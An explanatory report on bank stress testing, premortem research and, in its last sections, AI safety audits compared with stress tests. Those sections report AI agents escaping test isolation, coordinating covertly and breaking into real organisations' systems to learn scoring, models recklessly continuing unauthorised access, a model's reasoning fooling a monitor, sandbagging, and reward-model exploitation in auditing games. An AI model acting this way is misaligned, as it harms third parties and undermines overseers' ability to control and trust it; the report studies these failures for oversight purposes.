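In December 2024 bank trade associations sued the Federal Reserve, arguing that it should publish its models and scenarios for comment before using them to set capital requirements. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, largely agrees about disclosure. In *Welcome Remarks* (2025), she promised detailed descriptions of every model, including its assumptions, its limitations and the reasons for the main choices. In February 2026 she said that waiting for comments would allow the Federal Reserve to "correct any deficiencies in our supervisory models", as quoted in regreport.info's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026).

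This is a good argument if the aim is to expose hidden assumptions, because the supervisor makes some too, and outsiders can challenge them only if the supervisor has written them down. For example, the income models described earlier project more income under stress after a good year. Bowman's proposal included changes to this part of the test.

Barr replied that the Federal Reserve already published a good deal about its models and phased in major changes over two years. He compared full disclosure to handing out the exam questions in advance. Banks could move into assets whose risks the models underestimate, and if many banks chose the same assets, the whole system would become more fragile. They might also spend less on their own risk management and keep less capital above the requirement.

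He also expects the comments to be one-sided, since banks will object when a model overstates their losses and keep quiet when it understates them. Suppose the models overstate losses by €1 billion in each of five portfolios and understate them by €1 billion in each of five others, so the total is right. If banks persuade the supervisor to correct the first five, each corrected model is more accurate, but the total is €5 billion too low. People outside the industry could point out the understated losses, but few of them have the banks' data or as much money at stake.

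Barr also worries that a formal round of comments will make the models too slow to change. He cites the test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, whose supervisor never updated its model. The precedent is relevant, but the damage from slow updates may be limited, because Frame and colleagues found that even regular updates would have given less than a year's warning.

Barr's example of the macro hedges supports secrecy less than he suggests. Banks bought them before the Federal Reserve had proposed full disclosure, because they already knew the scenario would be a deep recession. Supervisors could prevent some gaming by varying the scenarios more, which Barr also favours.

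Banks' ability to adjust to a scenario also depends on when it is published. Niepmann and Stebunovs note that the European tests of 2014 and 2016 used balance sheets from the end of December and that the authorities published the scenarios some months later, so banks could not rearrange their loans in response. The Federal Reserve published its draft scenario for 2026 in October 2025, changed little in the final version, and tested balance sheets from the end of 2025, which gave banks about two months to adjust. A supervisor can avoid this risk by testing balance sheets dated before the draft is published.

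### The decision of September 2026

On 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve's board approved the reforms by six votes to one, with Barr voting against. The Federal Reserve will now ask for comments every year on its scenarios and on major changes to its models, and it will adjust the test's calendar. Campbell (2026), in *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms*, reported that public comments had led to two new provisions in the rules.

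The Federal Reserve expects capital requirements to vary about half as much from year to year, with no material effect on their overall level. Averaging each bank's last two results could by itself produce a reduction of that size. Each new result replaces the oldest one, so the average changes by half the difference between those two. If results vary randomly around a steady level, results two years apart typically differ by as much as results one year apart, so averaging halves the usual yearly change.

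When results follow a trend, a two-year average lags behind them. If a bank's projected fall in capital grows from 3 to 4 to 5 percentage points, the average is 3.5 and then 4.5, rising as fast as the latest result but staying half a point below it. The Levy Economics Institute objects to this delay because requirements would be slow to rise if later tests took better account of high interest rates. At the moment, the delay makes the rule slightly stricter, because the projected fall for all the banks together has shrunk from 2.8 points in 2024 to 1.6 in 2026. The delay is a drawback, though a modest one for finding weaknesses, as long as the Federal Reserve continues to publish each year's result separately.

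The decision to keep the old buffers until 2027 had a similar effect. *DFAST 2026* (2026), an analysis by Risk.net, found that 23 of the 30 banks with an earlier result lost less capital in the 2026 test than in their previous one, and that 16 banks would have had a lower requirement without the freeze.

Barr would rather separate the test from capital requirements. Regulation would set the buffer directly, at 2.5% for most banks outside the largest group and higher for the largest banks with big trading businesses. In his view, this would remove the legal reason for publishing the models and free supervisors to run several scenarios. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the campaign group Better Markets, also wants supervisors to use the test to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions, according to 鲍.

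Their proposal would remove most of the reward for gaming the test. But it would also give banks less reason to take the test seriously, which is the usual problem with exploratory scenarios. In 2011 European banks raised capital before the results came out, partly because they faced a deadline and a published pass mark. Without that threat, supervisors would need another way to make banks fix the weaknesses a test found.

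### Should supervisors model risk at all?

In *Math Gone Mad*, Kevin Dowd (2014), an economist who had helped write the 2008 paper on 25-sigma losses, called for a law forbidding financial regulators to model risk. He would replace stress tests with a simple, high capital ratio. His main objection is that requiring all banks to satisfy one official model exposes them all to the risks it omits, whereas banks using different methods would make different mistakes.

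Dowd also doubts that complicated models are worth their cost. He cites a 2002 study by Berkowitz and O'Brien of the value-at-risk models of six large US banks. In that study, a much simpler statistical model, fitted only to each bank's past profits and losses, adjusted better than the banks' own models when markets became volatile. As for the officials who would run the models, he recalls that the Federal Reserve's chairman told Congress in July 2008 that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were in no danger of failing.

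A simple capital ratio is hard to game with hedges or favourable assumptions, but it has to be high enough, and the one for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac was far too low. A ratio that ignores risk also requires the same capital for €1 billion of government bonds as for €1 billion of credit card loans, which gives a bank a reason to prefer the loans. Silicon Valley Bank's managers could not have learned from the ratio that they were relying on depositors to stay. High capital therefore works better alongside a search for hidden assumptions than in place of one.

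### Which findings apply to reverse stress tests?

Banks use the same kinds of loss models in reverse tests, so the evidence on adjusted models applies there too. Given the same 2016 scenario and loans, the banks' 2016 models projected losses about a quarter lower than their 2014 models did. If losses grow in proportion to the shock, a bank that made this change would need a shock a third larger to reach its failure point, and its managers could more easily dismiss that scenario as far-fetched. They have less reason to adjust models for reverse tests, which don't directly affect capital requirements, but they still have some, because they can avoid fixing anything if the failure looks implausible.

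Knowing a reverse stress test in advance helps a bank much less, because even if the supervisor announces the failure point years ahead, the bank still has to find the scenarios itself. The macro hedge would also lose most of its usefulness. If the contract pays out when share prices fall by half, the staff have to look for a failure in which prices fall by only 45%, or in which the crash comes a month after the contract expires. Either scenario would reveal the assumption behind the hedge.

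Dowd's objection to a single official model is also weaker when each bank uses its own model and scenario. It still partly applies, because the New Zealand banks described a variety of events but traced most of their large credit losses to unemployment and property prices.

Researchers could measure how often banks repeat scenarios in their reverse stress tests, since a bank may learn which scenario satisfies its supervisor and submit it again with new dates. British supervisors have required these tests since 2010, so they could check how often a bank's main scenarios changed from year to year, and whether they changed before or after the dangers they described appeared in the news. Reverse tests have no equivalent of the market-reaction studies, because investors rarely see the results. Comparing projected with actual losses would not work either, because the bank chooses the loss at the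 start.

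## Does assuming that failure has happened help people find causes they would have missed?

Reverse stress tests rest on the idea that people who start by assuming a failure will find causes they would otherwise have missed. Psychologists have tested this idea on students, engineers and car mechanics. People who assume that a plan has failed become less confident in it and can list more reasons for the failure. There is much less evidence that they find the right reasons. People who start with an incomplete list of causes also barely notice what is missing.

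### What the 30% figure measures

The psychologist Gary Klein made the idea popular in business. In *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), he wrote that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". The only evidence he cites for this is a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington.

Collins points out in *The premortem* that people in that study who treated an event as certain gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who treated it as possible, but the researchers did not assess how good the reasons were. Someone who would have listed ten reasons would list about thirteen, and the extra three might include the flaw that would make the plan fail, or they might all be trivial.

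Mitchell and colleagues also varied separately two things that the popular version combines, which are whether the event lay in the past or the future and whether it was certain or only possible. The date made little difference, but people who took the event as certain gave longer explanations with more specific incidents. They might say, for example, that a supplier went bankrupt in March rather than that the market was weak. A bank therefore gains little by describing its failure as a past event. Certainty seems to help because it stops staff from spending the meeting arguing about whether the bank would fail, and a reverse stress test already rules out that argument by fixing the point of failure.

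### Trials of the premortem

In Klein's premortem, a leader tells a team that its project has failed spectacularly. The members each spend a few minutes writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, then take turns reading one aloud, starting with the project manager. The manager later reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

One of Klein's examples concerns software for military planners of air campaigns. A team member who had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting said during the premortem that one algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The developers had already written a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it. The premortem exposed the plan's hidden assumption about the laptops in time, but at least one person already knew about the problem, so the exercise worked by getting people to speak and required little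 imagination. That could be valuable in a bank, since one banker told British officials that nobody had an incentive to show management a severe test. However, Klein helped devise the method, and his article describes only successes.

In a controlled test in 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, using one of five procedures. According to Collins, the premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence also recovered most in the premortem group. Nobody carried out the plan, so the study can't show whether the loss or the recovery of confidence was justified. Reverse stress tests also end with remedies, so a bank's board may similarly be reassured by remedies that nobody has tried.

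Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, repeated the confidence test with 53 students and a more familiar problem. The students read that their university might have had a security breach and that they had five days to change their passwords. Some imagined that the plan had failed completely, some imagined that it had succeeded completely, and a control group did an unrelated task. Confidence fell about 0.8 standard deviations more among students who imagined failure than in the other groups. Students who imagined success did not differ reliably from the control group, perhaps because people who read a plan already picture it working.

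In a second experiment with 43 students, Keysor and colleagues found no difference in confidence between people who did the premortem alone and people who did it in groups. This is weak evidence that working in a group makes no difference to confidence, because an experiment of that size would miss a gap of half a standard deviation about two-thirds of the time.

The trial most relevant to a risk department used experienced staff and a case with a known outcome. Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) divided 101 programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave them a plan to fit a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously used only a contact fuse. Each team had 45 minutes to identify risks and suggest changes, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem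 teams found more risks that the panel rated both creative and plausible, and they proposed better changes. Collins reports that they were also more likely to find serious risks that the people in the real case behind the exercise had missed.

This is the best evidence that assuming failure helps people find overlooked causes, but it comes from only 17 to 25 teams. The premortem was also compared with plain brainstorming, whereas a risk department would want to know whether it beats another structured method, such as asking for the worst case.

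The largest set of studies is less encouraging. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three preregistered experiments and a pilot, with 2,345 people in all. Participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal, or estimated how many anagrams they would solve. The premortem again reduced overconfidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people who did it blamed more of their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, and less on their own skill or effort. They were no more likely than the others to take action, such as doing more research or changing their prediction.

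Some of that blame was reasonable, since a fan can't influence a basketball game, but the same habit would be a serious fault in a bank. The European Central Bank's 2026 exercise asked for geopolitical events, which gave every bank an outside cause to blame. A bank may correctly describe how a war raised interest rates and led to a €3 billion loss, but never mention a decision it could have changed, which was to buy long-term bonds with customers' deposits.

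### The branches nobody missed

Engineers often use a fault tree, a diagram that starts with a failure and branches into its possible causes. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when such a diagram is incomplete. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the details.

Students saw a diagram of reasons a car might not start. It had six main branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused. Other students saw the diagram with three of the six main branches removed. Anyone who noticed the omission should have counted the missing causes under "all other problems". The experimenters repeated the study with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years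 of experience.

| Who estimated, and what was missing | "Other" on the full diagram | What "other" should have become | What people gave it | Part of the missing share they noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students; starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| Students; battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| Mechanics; starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

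Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. That is a little harsh, because with the same branches missing, the mechanics noticed 41% of what was missing, compared with 16% for the students. But only 29 mechanics took part, and even they overlooked more than half.

This result raises doubts about reverse stress testing because the participants already knew that the car had failed to start, yet they still overlooked causes missing from the list. However, they were only dividing percentages among the causes they were shown, and a team that has to write its own list may do better. The order of work in a bank could therefore matter. Staff who begin with the risk department's standard categories are in the same position as someone looking at a pruned diagram, whereas Klein's procedure begins with a blank sheet.

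In a second experiment, people who saw a pruned diagram also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. The small bank in the earlier calculation made the same mistake when it left withdrawals off its list.

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations for why people overlook causes missing from a fault tree. People might not think of the missing causes, they might file them under one of the remaining branches, or they might trust the diagram's designer to have included everything important. The first explanation held broadly, and ambiguous categories made the problem worse. Trust in the designer accounted for none of the effect. Warning a board that a list may be incomplete is therefore unlikely to be enough, because the directors still have to think of what is missing. Clearer categories would help with the ambiguity. A forced sale of bonds,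 for instance, could count as a market risk or a liquidity risk, and each team might assume that the other is dealing with it.

Experts are also poor at judging how much stress something can take, which people running a reverse test must do once they have a scenario. Slovic and colleagues describe a 1976 study in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be built before the clay beneath it gave way. Each gave a range they thought had a 50% chance of containing the true height, and all seven ranges missed it. If the ranges had been that reliable and the engineers' errors independent, the chance of all seven missing would have been 1 in 128.

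### When one explanation crowds out the others

Explaining a possible outcome can also make it seem more likely. In 1991 the psychologist Derek Koehler reviewed experiments in which people judged an outcome more likely after explaining or imagining it. To explain something, people temporarily treat it as true, and they then interpret the evidence in that light. Slovic and colleagues had noticed a similar effect in public debate, where discussing a remote hazard can make it seem more likely, whatever the evidence. Their example is the geneticists who raised the hypothetical dangers of recombinant DNA, then came to regret it as the speculation grew.

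If explaining a failure makes it seem more likely, a premortem should lower confidence in a sound plan as well as a bad one, which casts doubt on the confidence results. A drop in confidence doesn't show that people have found a real flaw, and it is useful only if they were too confident to begin with, as the sports fans were and planners often are.

A second danger for banks is that the first vivid scenario will make the others look less likely. The example bank's staff could spend a month working out which car suppliers would default and when, and end up sure that the bank would fail this way. The run on deposits, which they had sketched in an afternoon, would then seem far-fetched.

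Edward Hirt and Keith Markman (1995) found that people who explained two hypothetical outcomes made less biased judgements of likelihood than people who explained one. The second outcome did not have to be the opposite of the first, as long as it was plausible. But Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) found that listing ten ways an event could have gone differently made people who already knew the outcome more convinced that it had been likely. People seem to take the difficulty of thinking of ten alternatives as a sign that there were no real alternatives.

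A bank could ask each staff member for two or three ways it might fail, then pool the answers. Asking each person for ten might lead staff to believe that the bank is safer than they had thought.

### Knowing that it is only an exercise

Dan Davies, a former bank analyst who writes about finance, argued in 2026 that people who know an exercise is a simulation understate how bad things would be. The premortem trials don't refute this, because although participants lost confidence even when they knew the failure was imaginary, they might have lost much more if they had thought it was real.

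The failure point fixes the size of the loss, so staff running a reverse stress test can't understate it, but they can understate how bad the rest of the scenario would be. The assumptions of calm depositors and ambitious sale prices in the 2026 European exercise fit this pattern.

The calm depositors may instead reflect the limits of banks' models. The ECB (2026) found that many banks' stress-testing frameworks do not capture the links between capital losses and liquidity well. A deposit model that ignores the capital ratio will project stable deposits however seriously staff take the exercise. Davies's argument fits better where people rather than models chose the figure, such as the price a bank expects for its mortgages, although the bank may have chosen that figure to make its rescue plan look good.

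### From students to bank boards

The fault-tree result probably applies to risk departments, since it held for professionals and these departments also work from lists of risk types. But unlike the mechanics, a department can compare its list with past failures at other banks, and it has weeks to do so.

It is harder to say how much a premortem would help the same department. Gallop, Willy and Bischoff's teams had relevant experience, but they had only 45 minutes and nothing at stake. With several weeks, a team that started by brainstorming might catch up with one that started with a premortem. Bank staff may also be criticising a business that their own managers built. That could make the permission to speak more valuable than it was in the experiment, or it could lead people to write down only safe answers, such as wars and recessions.

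The finding that people took no more action than before is less worrying for banks, because a supervisor can press a bank to act on its stress test results, while a sports fan is free to ignore an imagined loss.

The people whose confidence fell in these trials had thought up the reasons for failure themselves. A bank's directors usually receive a finished report with two or three scenarios, so they are closer to the students who looked at somebody else's diagram. Directors could spend ten minutes writing down their own reasons for the bank's failure before opening the report, then ask the staff about any it leaves out.

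## What do AI safety audits already have in common with stress tests, and what have they missed?

AI developers use tests, safeguards and procedures to keep their models from causing serious harm. Most of these measures developed independently of bank supervision, but each of the main ones resembles some part of a stress test. In the summer of 2026, two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, learned that their tests had relied on a false assumption, after models being tested had broken into the systems of real organisations.

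### What could the model do?

Developers run dangerous-capability evaluations to find out how much harm a model could do if someone misused it or lost control of it. They often measure hacking skill with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model tries to break into a practice computer and retrieve information the evaluator has hidden there. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company, which makes the Claude models, began with 40 such challenges in February 2025 and has since added harder ones.

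The nearest equivalent to an AI capability evaluation in a stress test is the list of a bank's exposures. Both show how much could go wrong before protections are considered, and evaluators often switch off a model's safeguards to see what it can do without them. OpenAI points out that current models use tools and work through many steps, so their performance varies with the test environment and the set-up around them. A model may fail a task with poor tools and succeed with better ones, just as two banks with identical loans can report different losses because their loss models differ.

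Tests also become less informative once a model solves nearly every task, because its score can't show how much more it could do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, found that Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 had reached this point on most of the company's tests of how well it could work on its own. Anthropic's claim that the risk from automated research was very low therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Even if all 16 had agreed, a random sample of that size couldn't rule out that one colleague in six disagreed. A larger survey would reduce that uncertainty, but people at the same company may share blind spots.

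### Safety cases and the search for flaws

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power have long used them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any large training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star", a goal it has not yet put into practice.

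Writing a safety case can reveal hidden assumptions because it requires stating what each conclusion depends on. Reviewers then look for reasons a claim might be false, which safety engineers call defeaters. Suppose a developer argues that it can safely test a model's hacking skills without safeguards because the test computers have no internet connection. One defeater is that somebody left a connection open, which the developer can check by trying to connect. Another is that the model might find a way to escape, which is much harder to rule out.

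This is the part of current practice closest to a reverse stress test, since the reviewer assumes the conclusion is false and asks how that could have happened. It also has the same weakness, because somebody has to think of the defeater, and a tidy diagram of the argument may mislead reviewers as the pruned fault tree misled the mechanics.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models scheme against their developers, is examining one such argument at OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims it will assess:

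- training did not reward models for subverting human control;
- strong tests do not bring out such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it during use inside the company;
- the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

The third claim depends partly on the fourth. If a model could plan an attempt without leaving detectable reasoning, a clean record would be weaker evidence that it had never tried. A reviewer who checked each claim separately could miss this dependence.

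### Risk reports and outside reviews

Anthropic also publishes risk reports explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and why. These reports resemble a bank's own capital assessment, because the firm judges itself and someone else reviews the judgement.

The outside reviews have varied in depth. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of its August 2026 report. A reviewer who sees only the report can check whether its conclusions follow from the stated facts, but would struggle to notice if one of those facts was wrong. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing.

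For a second review of the same report, METR had a good deal of other private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An early warning is useful only if somebody notices it in time, so this disagreement matters even though both sides thought the risk was low.

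METR has also examined several companies at once, which is closer to a supervisory stress test. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participant gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to private information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. It designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a company had just released a model. An assessor that can see inside several companies can find weaknesses that no single firm could see, as the European Central Bank could in 2026. But the companies decided which of their private information METR could publish.

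### Scenarios in the EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring hypothetical scenarios. The Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter agree to identify large-scale risks, write scenarios for each one, and use them to model how the harm might occur. They must then decide whether each risk is acceptable, using criteria they set in advance.

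Four kinds of risk are compulsory: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers all four.

The Code starts from a harm and works back to its causes, so its scenarios look more like those of a reverse stress test than like the Federal Reserve's recession scenario. It also shares the main gap in the British rule for banks, because it lets the developer choose how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them. The Code does not require developers to make a scenario worse until the safeguards fail. A developer could therefore write a scenario in which a criminal asks a model for help with a cyberattack, show that the safeguards would block the request, and stop there.

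### The test environments that were not isolated

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models were working as agents, with each copy using software tools to pursue its task alone. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

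Anthropic began to check its own hacking tests on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. In each one, a Claude model working on a capture-the-flag challenge had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. This first search missed some records, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January. In September, Anthropic reported that it had then searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found nothing else as serious.

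Unlike OpenAI's agents, the Claude models did not need to break out, because a configuration error had left the test computers connected to the internet. The same evaluation firm, Irregular, supplied all four exercises. OpenAI reports that a similar error in one of Irregular's tests let an OpenAI model exploit a real website. The two competitors both depended on Irregular's settings, so a review of either company's own systems would not have found the fault.

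The instructions to the Claude models stated that they had no internet access, but nobody had checked that the environment was isolated. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular and says that neither firm knew about the open connection. Trying to load an outside web page from the test computer would probably have revealed it. About six months passed between the first incident and its discovery, and Anthropic started looking only because another company had announced a break-in. By the standard used here for surfacing a hidden assumption, the tests failed, because the incidents exposed the false assumption before the people relying on it had checked it.

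Telling the models that they were offline may also have made matters worse. In their written reasoning, they often treated the real systems as part of the exercise. In July Anthropic largely accepted this reasoning and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, but it withdrew that judgement in September. When its researchers reran parts of the most serious incident with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model, Claude Mythos 5, usually continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that it was reckless in pursuing its task.

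The test designers had also assumed that a model could solve its task within the rules. METR found that the OpenAI agents that first looked for ways to cheat were usually those that had received an impossible task by mistake. Some of the Claude models also looked elsewhere after they could not reach their intended target. Anthropic now asks evaluators to confirm beforehand that each challenge has a solution.

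### What the earlier checks had missed

Anthropic's pre-release audits had not shown that its models could behave this badly. The company had never run a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. When it built one after the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. These rates come from simulations and could differ in a real environment.

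Anthropic also tested whether its monitoring systems would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. This stress test used a historical scenario and exposed a dependence between two safeguards. One set of monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated also persuaded the monitor. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action, caught the behaviour reliably.

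A sealed environment would have prevented the four Claude incidents but would not have made the models behave better. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

In the spring, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admits that "what this work missed was evaluations", especially those run by outside firms. Its list of dangers had left out tests, perhaps because people think of a test as protection and not as a source of risk. Anthropic also says it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

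Evaluators must now verify the isolation before every evaluation and monitor each run as it happens. They must also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because an instruction still applies if a connection turns out to be open.

### Who does the checking?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees. He cited the bank supervisors who work inside the institutions they oversee (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). The company began in October with a team from METR (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

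Six METR employees now have Anthropic equipment and desks, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026).

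On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including any that the company's own tests and monitors missed. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the quality of those tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks like contract work.

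Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but the programme looks much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo Research, for example, can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right to explain the limits of Apollo's work as essential to the agreement.

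| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Bank supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Nearly the same as Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, data, records and staff for four months | A legal right to information |
| Publication | Its own analysis, with some redactions | Two reports, with redactions of confidential material | Usually keeps examination findings secret |
| Power to order changes | None | None | Yes |
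| Who decides whether it continues | Anthropic | OpenAI and Apollo Research | The authority and lawmakers |

AI assessors can therefore tell the public more than bank examiners usually do, but they can't make a company fix anything. Gyges argues that METR is no real check on Anthropic because it is too small, is too close socially to the company's staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The last point is the strongest. METR published its disagreement with Anthropic over the early-warning threshold, which shows that it will contradict the company, but Anthropic decides what to do about the disagreement.

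Unlike bank examiners, METR needed an invitation to investigate OpenAI. Its three investigators spent six days at the company. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could redact private information. The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. METR acknowledges that its worry about discouraging future invitations from companies influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions.

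Examiners who have legal powers may not use them on the right problem. In August 2026 two US bank regulators moved to limit their supervisory warnings and enforcement actions to material financial risks and focus less on processes and documents, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. Under a similar rule for AI, an examiner who found that nobody was verifying a network setting might have had to treat the lapse as a process concern until a model had used the setting to attack someone.

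Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. This is a good reason to let assessors in sooner, but they also need a reason to look. Anthropic's employees already had employee-level access and did not notice the open connection for half a year.

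### Auditing games

Bank supervisors rarely know how many weaknesses a bank has, so they can't say what share a test found. AI researchers can avoid this problem by planting a weakness themselves. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden weakness, and other teams try to find it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. During training, a second model often scores a model's answers, sometimes wrongly. The researchers taught a model about a list of supposed scoring errors, including a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained it to exploit some of them. The model also began to do other things it had learned the scorer would rate highly, even though training had never rewarded them.

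Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. The three teams that could examine its training data and internal workings found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only send it messages, did not. This supports giving assessors deep access, but with only four teams, a success rate of three in four is compatible with a true rate from about 20% to 99%.

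Trenton Bricken and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the same task in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*. A single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time, and combining the results of many investigations raised this to 42%. An agent's failure to find a hidden objective would therefore have been weak evidence that the model had none.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, including researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, describes another game with a more worrying result. Some of the five models in it had learned to hide their abilities in certain conditions, and the auditors could not reliably tell which ones. Tests that relied only on the models' answers failed because the deceptive models imitated a weaker model convincingly. Further training on a single correct example brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes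 improved the honest models too, so it could produce false alarms. A low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation may therefore mean that a model is weak or that it is hiding what it can do.

This game also shows why it helps to include models without the flaw. A study of bank failures can show which weaknesses a test missed, but not how often the test would have flagged a sound bank.

Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so success rates in these games are only a rough guide to how well a real audit would work. The games have also focused on the model, but the open connection of 2026 was a fault in the equipment around the model. Developers could plant flaws in that equipment too, for instance by connecting some test environments to a harmless outside server and counting how often the routine pre-test check finds the connection.

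## How would a reverse stress test of an AI safety measure run, and where does the comparison with banks break down?

Nobody appears to have published a proposal for AI developers to run reverse stress tests, at least under that name. But several proposals come close, and the banking rules can supply most of the steps they lack.

### What people have proposed

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts the international bank capital rules to the models that developers use inside their own companies. Riskier models would face tighter controls, just as banks must hold more capital against riskier assets, and a government coordinator would watch for weaknesses that appear at several developers at once. Developers would also plan how to shut down a dangerous model, as large banks must plan for their own failure, partly because such a plan exposes hidden dependencies. The proposed exercises,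 such as an insider's attempt to steal from a developer, start with an event and measure the response, as ordinary stress tests do.

Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* lists bank stress testing among the fields where tests may serve more to reveal risks than to trigger enforcement. This description fits reverse stress tests better than the main American test, whose results directly affect banks' capital requirements.

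*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest match to a reverse test. It describes an imaginary company, RobotCorp, that is considering whether to let an AI agent write code for robots that work beside people. The decision-maker must suppose that the decision has proved unsafe within six months, then explain what they misjudged. Another question is what a saboteur inside the company would do to bring about an unsafe decision. Barrett and colleagues have not yet tried these questions on a real decision-maker.

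*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes "alignment stress tests", in which a team picks out a property that the argument for a model's safety relies on and searches for a case where the property fails. This works only once somebody has noticed that the argument relies on that property. A reverse stress test starts with the harm, so it can help find properties that nobody had noticed.

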